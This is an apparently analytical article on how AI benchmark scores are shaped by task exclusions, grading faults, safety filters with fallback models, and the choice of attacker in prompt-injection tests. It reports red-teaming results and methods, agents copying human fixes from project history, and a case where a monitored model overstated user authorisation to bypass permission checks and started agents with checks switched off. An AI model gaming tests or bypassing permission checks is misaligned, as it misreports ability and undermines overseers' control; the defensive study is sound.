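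Outsiders could not recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone either. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks.

Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026, according to Morph, which draws on the documentation in Scale's code repository. The public set now has 642 validated tasks, 89 fewer than before, and includes a hard subset called HARD-51. The agent works offline, and the grader then tests its edits in a fresh environment. Scale reports that the reference solutions pass on all 642 tasks.

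That check shows that the environments work and that each task has at least one solution the tests accept. It cannot detect tests that reject other correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. If all the V2 tasks come from the original set, V2 must still contain at least 111 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agent review flagged as broken. Scale may have repaired those tasks or disagreed that they were broken.

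Working offline also blocks some ways of finding the answer, but agents had found one that didn't need internet access. They could look up the human repair in each project's full change history, which the original containers included. Morph cites a March 2026 bug report in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, had done this in 21 of 100 tasks. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report within a week. Epoch deletes the later history from its SWE-bench Verified containers to prevent this.

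Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable. If removing 89 tasks had been Scale's only change, a model that solved 587 of the 731 original tasks (80.3%) could score anywhere from 77.6% to 91.4% on V2 with no change in ability. Anyone who downloads the benchmark now gets V2 unless they ask for the old version.

### Episodes that nobody graded

A task can also drop out of the measurement without anyone deciding to exclude it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this on Princeton's HAL leaderboard. HAL had run nine models on its airline customer-service test in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, designed for that test, and Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggested that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

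The benchmark grades an episode only if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a last message and quit before the customer could reply, so the grader never ran and the software recorded those episodes as failures. Only 51% of Generalist's episodes reached the grader, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

If a published success rate is 30% and 49% of episodes were ungraded, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Liu narrowed this range without rerunning any agent, by replaying the recorded actions and applying the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose to 43%, and the gap between the scaffolds closed. With o4-mini, the rate rose from 18% to 38%.

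Most of this gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. But Tool-Calling had always been scored by the same rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's rate rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed episodes. Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, down from eight, though many of the remaining gaps were too small to be meaningful.

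HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks. They now describe the Generalist scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with the Tool-Calling scores, but have not changed the numbers.

The grading software for SWE-Bench Pro had a similar fault, according to a proposed fix that Morph describes. With one way of running the tests, the software waited only 60 seconds for a result. Many test suites for Go and JavaScript projects take longer, and the software recorded those tasks as unsolved without displaying an error.

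### What regrading does to a ranking

When maintainers correct a benchmark, they can apply the new rules to saved transcripts instead of rerunning every agent. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, another benchmark of customer-service agents, and got three quite different results.

The maintainers had announced that old and new scores on the banking tasks could not be compared after a correction to the grader. Regrading changed some failures to passes but never the reverse. Some entries gained more than others, which moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries.

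In the airline tasks, the maintainers had changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. They listed the changes but did not warn that scores would no longer be comparable. In theory, the changes could have moved a score by up to 28 points. Liu regraded 800 recorded attempts, and 77 changed result, some in each direction. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

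The third case was a software error. The regrading program misidentified how four files of telecom results had been recorded, and it rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings about individual actions but printed a score as usual.

### When is an exclusion sound?

The safest exclusions follow a rule that the developer set before seeing any results. For example, the developer might exclude every task whose reference solution fails on its machines, since that doesn't depend on how the agent performed. Excluding tasks that look unfair can also be sound if the reviewers don't know which tasks the agent failed.

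Reviewing only the failures biases the score, even if every correction is right. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, but the grader has wrongly failed 15 good solutions and wrongly passed 15 bad ones. A developer that checks only the failures will restore the 15 good solutions and raise the score from 80% to 83%. If it checks the passes as well, the score stays at 80%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that o3 often failed. That was a sensible way to find out why scores had stalled, but a score recalculated without those 82 tasks would have had this bias.

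The same rule must also apply to every model in a comparison. If a developer removes the tasks its own agent could not run but copies a rival's score from the full set, it is comparing results from two different tests. Exclusions that depend on the model, such as leaving out tasks blocked by its safeguards, are especially hard to apply equally.

Finally, the developer should publish the identifiers of the missing tasks. With only the number of missing tasks, readers can calculate a range of possible scores, but with the identifiers they can compare models on the tasks that both attempted. Readers would need only OpenAI's list of 23 missing tasks and Anthropic's result on each task to recalculate Claude Sonnet 4's score on the 477 tasks that GPT-5 attempted.

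## Was the tested agent the one that users get?

A developer can test an agent that most customers cannot use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but safety filters stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

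### What happens when a filter steps in

The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic explains that when they flagged a request made in its apps to the previous public model, Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Flagged requests made through the API, the interface that programmers use, failed unless the customer had turned on this fallback. Some other interfaces always used it.

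A tester can therefore run the model bare, with filters that block requests, with filters and a fallback model, or inside a finished product that adds its own instructions and tools. Let f be the share of tasks on which the filters step in, and u the success rate on the other tasks. On the flagged tasks, let m be the model's own success rate and b the rate when the fallback model takes over. Then

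bare score = (1 − f)u + fm

score with fallback = (1 − f)u + fb

score with refusals counted as failures = (1 − f)u.

Suppose a model refuses a fraction f of the tasks, and that on those tasks its success rate would otherwise be m and the fallback model's is b. Using the fallback lowers the overall score by f(m − b), which is small if the fallback model is nearly as good at those tasks. Counting refusals as failures lowers it by fm.

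On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. A fallback occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If the two did equally well on the other trials, the fallbacks lowered the success rate by about 18 points in the trials where they occurred. That estimate is rough, since chance could explain much of the 3.7-point gap. If Anthropic had counted every trial with a fallback as a failure, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the two versions scored 95.5% and 95.0%.

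The difference was much larger on cybersecurity tests. In its June 2026 announcement, Anthropic charted results for Fable 5 in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to another model, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus 4.8 takes them over. The result in the announcement shows that the filters work, but a user of the app could still get about as much help as Opus 4.8 gives.

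### Which figure did Anthropic print?

In its announcement, Anthropic published separate Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for the two versions. The blogger paddo (2026) reproduces them in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The trade site TechSpot also gave both scores and noted that the higher one came from more permissive safety settings.

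The label is less clear in the system card's summary table, where Anthropic printed "56% (61%)" in a column headed "Claude Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1" and did not explain the parentheses in the caption. A later section gives each version's score in full, with standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but the filters could lower the score by anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

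The benchmark's tasks include physics simulation, formal proofs and programming for graphics chips. As paddo points out, Anthropic's description of them does not mention cybersecurity, so the filters seem to have stopped mostly harmless work. The word "earlier" in the footnote suggests that Anthropic improved the filters after the test. If so, the released version of Fable 5.1 may score above 55.8%.

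In June, Anthropic had given the two versions of the older model separate columns, but only four rows of the summary table had a score in both. For BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, the table gave only Mythos 5's score, 46.1% on the hard problems. Fable 5, the public version, fell back to Opus 4.8 for most biology requests. Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so a biologist using Fable 5 should have expected a result closer to that. Anthropic labelled the 46.1% correctly, but Fable 5 users had to know about the fallback to see that the score didn't apply to them.

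Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of its ProgramBench results because the benchmark involves rebuilding compiled programs, which the cyber filters block.

### How outside testers counted refusals

Outside testers had no access to Mythos 5 in June, so they had to decide what to do when Fable 5 refused a task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several solutions.

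Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5, so the filters lowered the score by about one point for users with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and by almost 39 points for users without it.

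The fallback made little difference on the Vals Index, which combines several kinds of work. Fable 5 scored 75.14% with it and 74.92% without it.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only blended scores, which count the fallback model's answers. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, falling back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. A blended score is a fair measure of the service if customers have the fallback switched on, but it partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

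Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and those that Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group, 17.6% for the second and 22.0% overall. GPT-5.5 scored higher both on the first group (23.8%) and overall (24.0%). Agents' Last Exam also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fully fit these pass rates. If the overall rate is a simple average, Opus 4.8 can have taken over only about 15% of tasks.

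Testers could also easily miss a fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

Vals AI again published both kinds of score in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives the number of tasks that used a fallback, from which readers can calculate how often Fable 5.1 succeeded alone:

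| Benchmark | Fallback answers counted | Tasks with a fallback counted as failures | Only tasks without a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks triggered the filters. The 41.8% covers only the other 67, which may have been easier, so it isn't a good estimate of how the model would score on the whole benchmark without filters. Excluding refused tasks has the same drawback as any other exclusion that depends on the model. LatchBio, which tests models on biology, found that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long tasks and that refusals were more common in certain categories, such as work on pathogens.

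A benchmark's topic doesn't reliably predict how often it will trigger the filters. The security company Endor Labs ran Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks, and the filters blocked none of them.

### The public version changes after release

A developer can change a model's filters without retraining it, so two tests of the same model may give different results. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and later re-released it with a new cyber filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on the coding benchmark APEX-SWE fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks on diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the score was almost the same (43.6% before and 43.3% after).

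The fallback model can change too. Anthropic originally used Opus 4.8 for blocked biology requests, but its later description of Fable 5's biology safeguards names the newer Opus 5. A score for the public version therefore needs to be reported with the test date and the names of both the main and fallback models.

### Safety tests with and without safeguards

Refusal tests measure whether a model turns down harmful requests. Anthropic ran its standard refusal tests on Mythos 5.1 without the extra filters that protect the public version, Fable 5.1. On single requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results can understate the protection that Fable 5.1 users have, because a filter may stop a request that the model would have answered.

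Anthropic also tested the model on its chat site, claude.ai, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the responses. Those results don't apply to a company that uses the model through the API and writes its own system prompt. For example, Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, while it worked on a training fix for future models. A counselling app built on the same model would not automatically have those instructions.

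Safeguards can also make a result worse. In a system card passage quoted by paddo, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Fallbacks also complicate prompt-injection tests, because the attack may reach a different model from the one being tested.

### Testing a model and testing an agent

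A model-level safety test usually measures how a model replies to a request. An agent-level test also covers what the system does with its tools, permissions and the content it reads. The two can give different results. For example, Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests, but it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as they did.

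Some failures can occur only in an agent. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A test that only grades replies could not have found them, because it gives the model no permission checks to bypass.

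A company that builds an agent on someone else's model makes many of the decisions that affect the agent's safety. It writes the instructions, chooses the tools, decides which actions need a person's approval and, with Fable 5, decides whether to switch on the fallback. The model developer's system card cannot cover every combination of these choices, and many agents have no published safety tests of their own.

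A test that uses a commercial product may not match how customers use it. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code, but with the "--bare" option and maximum reasoning effort. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, it used mini-SWE-agent, partly because another scaffold had caused 2.7 times as many timeouts. These are reasonable ways to compare models, but they don't measure Claude Code with its ordinary settings.

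A product can also give people access to abilities that the developer blocks in the public model. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Fable 5.1's score on a security benchmark is a poor guide to how well that product works, and readers can't tell from Mythos 5.1's score what a customer could make the product do.

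### Which version should developers report?

The main argument for reporting the bare model's results is that safeguards can fail or change. Anthropic considers it possible that a well-resourced state could steal Mythos 5's weights and use its biological abilities without any filters. A test of the filtered version would miss that danger. The bare model's score is also more useful for tracking technical progress, because a new filter doesn't affect it.

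The argument for reporting results for the public version is that customers need to know what they are buying. It is also the version that outsiders can check. *Behold Mythos!*, another article from The Batch's publisher, noted that no independent evaluations were available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.

The public version's benchmark score may still not match a typical customer's experience. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, about a fifth of trials involved a fallback. A customer whose work never involves the filtered subjects may therefore get results closer to the score without fallbacks, while a biologist may get results well below even the public version's score.

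When a developer reports both scores, readers can separate a change in the model from a change in its safeguards. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the public score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 42% to 56%, and the bare score rose from 45% to 61%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, not from looser filters. If a developer reports only one score, the public score is better for advertising a product, and the bare score is better for assessing how dangerous the model could be.

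## How does the choice of attacks determine the reported rate of prompt injection?

In September 2026, Anthropic published two attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios. One automated attacker succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts, and a newer version of it succeeded in 90.9%. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. To interpret the rate, a reader has to know what the tester counted as an attempt and as a success, which model the attacks were written for, and how many tries the attacker had.

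### Per attempt, per scenario and within k attempts

A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, as in AgentDojo, and an attempt is one run of a scenario with an attack in place. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is pass@k with success defined as the attacker reaching their goal. Testers also report a rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. This rate is hard to interpret unless they also report the number of attempts.

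The share of attempts that succeed can differ widely from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, even for the same model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition held by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, but participants hijacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate per attempt, 8.5%, and participants hijacked it in all 37 scenarios.

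The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successful attacks by all attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%.

The reported rate depends just as much on the definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and left no sign of it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 left no sign in about a quarter of the attempts where it carried out the action, so its rate would have been around 2% instead of 0.5% without the concealment rule.

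Some testers leave out attempts in which the agent never saw the attack. Anthropic did this in a browser test of Opus 4.5, because models take different routes through a website and encounter different numbers of planted instructions. Of the attacks that the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. Counting every attempt would have lowered both rates without making the agent any better at resisting attacks.

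### Does the rate on one try predict the rate on a hundred?

If every attempt had the same chance of success, readers could calculate the rate for any number of tries from the rate for one. Results for Opus 4.5 show how badly this can go wrong. They come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, an older Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With a constant 4.7% chance, the rate within a hundred attempts would be

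1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%.

The programmer Simon Willison transcribed the corresponding figures for two rivals from Anthropic's launch chart. The predictions in parentheses assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63% (99%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% (74%) | 87.8% (over 99.9%) |
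| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% (74%) | 92.0% (over 99.9%) |

The predictions are too high because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in the other 63%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over all scenarios, is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too, but all of them include some in which the attacks almost never work.

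In two other tests, repeated attempts also raised the success rate, but by less than a constant chance per attempt would have. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, an attacker in coding environments succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10% of the time within 200, whereas a constant 0.3% chance per attempt would give 45%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas a constant 57% chance would have made success practically certain.

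The attack success rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it is against a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from that rate to many attempts exaggerates the danger. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate directly at the number of attempts that matters.

The ART figures are also ambiguous because the launch chart's title, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either of two charts in Anthropic's system card. One covers only indirect injections. The other adds direct attacks and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get around the model's refusals) and shows higher success rates.

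### Where the benchmark's attacks come from

Gray Swan turned its competition into a benchmark by keeping attacks that had worked. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. They left the models unchanged, but the rates were much higher than in the competition:

| Model | All attempts in the competition | Selected attacks |
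|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the easiest to attack, but the selected attacks worked more often on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

The reported rate depends strongly on which model an attack was first used against. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models can therefore get a rate of zero for a strong model, even though other attacks would break it.

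For the same reason, it is unfair to compare a model that participants attacked with one that they did not. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude and GPT models and repeated them on the same models, at least half succeeded again. For Opus 4.5, that means at least 22 of the 44 original attacks. The whole set of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 67 times, so at least about a third of those successes came from these 44 attacks, which made up 1.6% of the set.

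### Claude Opus 5 in July and September

Anthropic used newer versions of this benchmark in two system cards. In July, it reported that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 in a single attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. In September, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%.

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Standard filters that can block requests | Not counted | Switched on |
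| Fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Yes, for some requests |
| Opus 5, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

For both versions, Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked well across a range of models. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of attacks would. It also suits comparisons between models, because an attack that works on only one model is of little use for testing the others.

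Anthropic also changed which models it compared. In July, it kept Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the chart but warned that its result was not directly comparable because competition participants had attacked that model. In September, it left out all models that participants had targeted, including some older Claude models. It explained that such models usually do worse because people often tailor their attacks to them. Dropping them also let Anthropic use nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

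The nine new scenarios could account for the whole increase. If the benchmark gives each scenario equal weight and Opus 5's rate on the original 28 was still 2.0%, its rate on the new ones would have to be

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 ≈ 13.5%.

That is plausible, but some of the new attacks may also have raised the rate on the old scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 2.6% in July. Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, had a rate 2.5 times as high in September (6.5%), which suggests that the test had become harder.

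The fallback may also have raised Opus 5's rate, because some of its requests were passed to Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts in July. Anthropic says fallbacks did not weaken robustness on this benchmark. For Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the two groups had different mixes of scenarios. About half of the coding runs fell back, compared with under 10% of those in which the agent used tools or operated a computer screen. Most successful attacks were in the screen-operating scenarios, so the comparison can't show whether the fallback model is equally robust.

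Excluding targeted models makes the comparison fairer, but it means the September figures measure only how well each model resists attacks developed against other models. Someone who wants to hijack an agent running on Opus 5 would develop attacks against Opus 5. Earlier Anthropic system cards included results from a bug bounty in which participants attacked the latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being prepared when the model was released.

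### How the ranking changes with the attacker

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on the September benchmark, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. It did far worse against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan also developed. Shade learns to attack a fixed set of scenarios by trying attacks on earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs it unchanged on the new models, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

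The table gives results for models with extended thinking but without probes, the extra filters Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions. The newer version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model | Benchmark, within 15 attempts | Older Shade, attempts | Older Shade, scenarios | Newer Shade, attempts | Newer Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
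| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% (July version) | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade and less robust against the newer one. Sonnet 5 did best against both versions, though in July it had a higher rate of prompt injection than Opus 5 on the general benchmark.

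Counting successful attempts also shows a larger difference between models than counting the scenarios broken at least once. The older Shade succeeded about 740 times against Fable 5.1 and 210 times against Opus 5, but it broke nearly the same number of scenarios, 31 and 27. It averaged 24 successes in each scenario it broke with Fable 5.1, and 8 with Opus 5. With the newer Shade, 200 attempts are enough to break almost every scenario at least once, so the scenario count hardly differs between models, but the success rate per attempt still ranges from 19% to 91%.

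Most of Fable 5.1's poor result against the older Shade came from the fallback model. Of the requests that received a valid response, the cybersecurity filter sent 95% to Opus 4.8, where 9.77% of the attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the newer Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a successful attack, and all the successes came through the fallback. The requests that Fable 5.1 answered don't show how it would have handled the others, because the filter had already removed those it flagged as suspicious.

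The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably caused Opus 5's worse result against Shade in September. In July, before Anthropic counted fallbacks, Shade broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September the older Shade broke it in 27, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 never fell back, and Shade broke it in 7 scenarios both times. But the fallback isn't the only reason for the changes in ranking, because even in July Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 on the general benchmark and lost to it against Shade.

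Sonnet 5's advantage did not extend to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shade's attacks on these agents succeeded in 2.25% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1 (2 of 2,800, one of them through the fallback). A company choosing a model for office work could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one choosing a model for coding.

The models' ranking changes again when probes are switched on. The newer Shade's success rate per attempt fell to 12.8% for Fable 5.1, 15.8% for Sonnet 5, 18.2% for Opus 5 and 34.1% for Fable 5. It still succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

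### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attacks that the tester fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes how the target responds and revises the attack. Shade falls between the two because it adapts to the scenarios and to older models but not to the model being tested.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks that were suited to each defence and given ample computing power. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

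For example, MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injection. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting. For two other defences, which change how the prompt presents the user's task, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. One of the four filters they tested blocked more attacks, but 71% still succeeded.

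These figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each one's original test setup and didn't apply every attack to every defence. The adaptive attacker was better informed and also had a much larger budget, so the gap between the static and adaptive rates reflects both changes. Either change is enough to make the original near-zero figure unreliable for a buyer.

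The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, had already found a similar gap in an AI agent. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

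CAISI's testers developed their attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace and measured their success rate on other tasks, so the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the tasks they were developed on. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. By contrast, Shade develops its attacks on the same 40 coding scenarios that Gray Swan uses to score it.

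CAISI also warns that an average can hide the most serious risks. The 57% average in its repeated-attempt test covered five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks achieved some of these goals far more often than others. Two agents with the same overall rate can therefore expose users to very different losses.

The attacker's skill matters even when all attackers can adapt. Nasr and colleagues found in one comparison that human participants collectively broke all the selected cases, while an automated search broke 69%. OpenAI found the reverse when it tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The gap may be partly because GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models.

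A reported rate of zero also depends on the choice of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a July test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic used auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. If no attack succeeds in n independent scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 2.3%. This limit applies only to similar scenarios and attacks. Anthropic explained in September that the attacks in its browser test came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to get past Opus 5 or auto mode.

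### Injection results for other developers' models

OpenAI reports injection resistance as the share of attacks that fail. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% for indirect injections in an internal test, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The share was 99.99% for attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted a similar pattern for the previous generation, whose failure rate was low for attacks sent directly in chat and higher for attacks arriving through tools and outside content.

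The 99.79% is an average per query, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's rates within 15 attempts. OpenAI does count repeated attempts in its test of jailbreaks over several turns, which the model passes only if it withstands every attack within the attacker's budget. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 lacked such a measure. In an outside test of that model, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns.

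OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to generate the attacks in its internal injection test and to make models more resistant during training. The test result may therefore partly reflect training against this attacker. OpenAI guards against this in its static jailbreak test by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it did not use to produce training data. It doesn't mention a similar split for the injection test. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan on an outside evaluation of Astra's resistance to injection.

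Anthropic's cards include Gray Swan's results for models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any rival, 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The gaps are large, but Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The figures also come from cards Anthropic wrote about its own models, and Google's and Meta's own tests may use different attacks.

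The competition may give some developers an advantage in later tests. Gray Swan gives its partners, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the attacks that worked on their own models so that they can make their next models resist them. But a developer that trains on those attacks may improve more on a benchmark with similar attacks than against unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, and Anthropic replaced ART with the newer Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. A test that every model passes can't show further progress, but dropping it leaves readers unable to compare new models with old ones.

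### Do adaptive tests overstate the danger?

Anthropic calls the assumptions behind its Shade tests deliberately permissive. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice. Participants in the Gray Swan competition had similar advantages, since they could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

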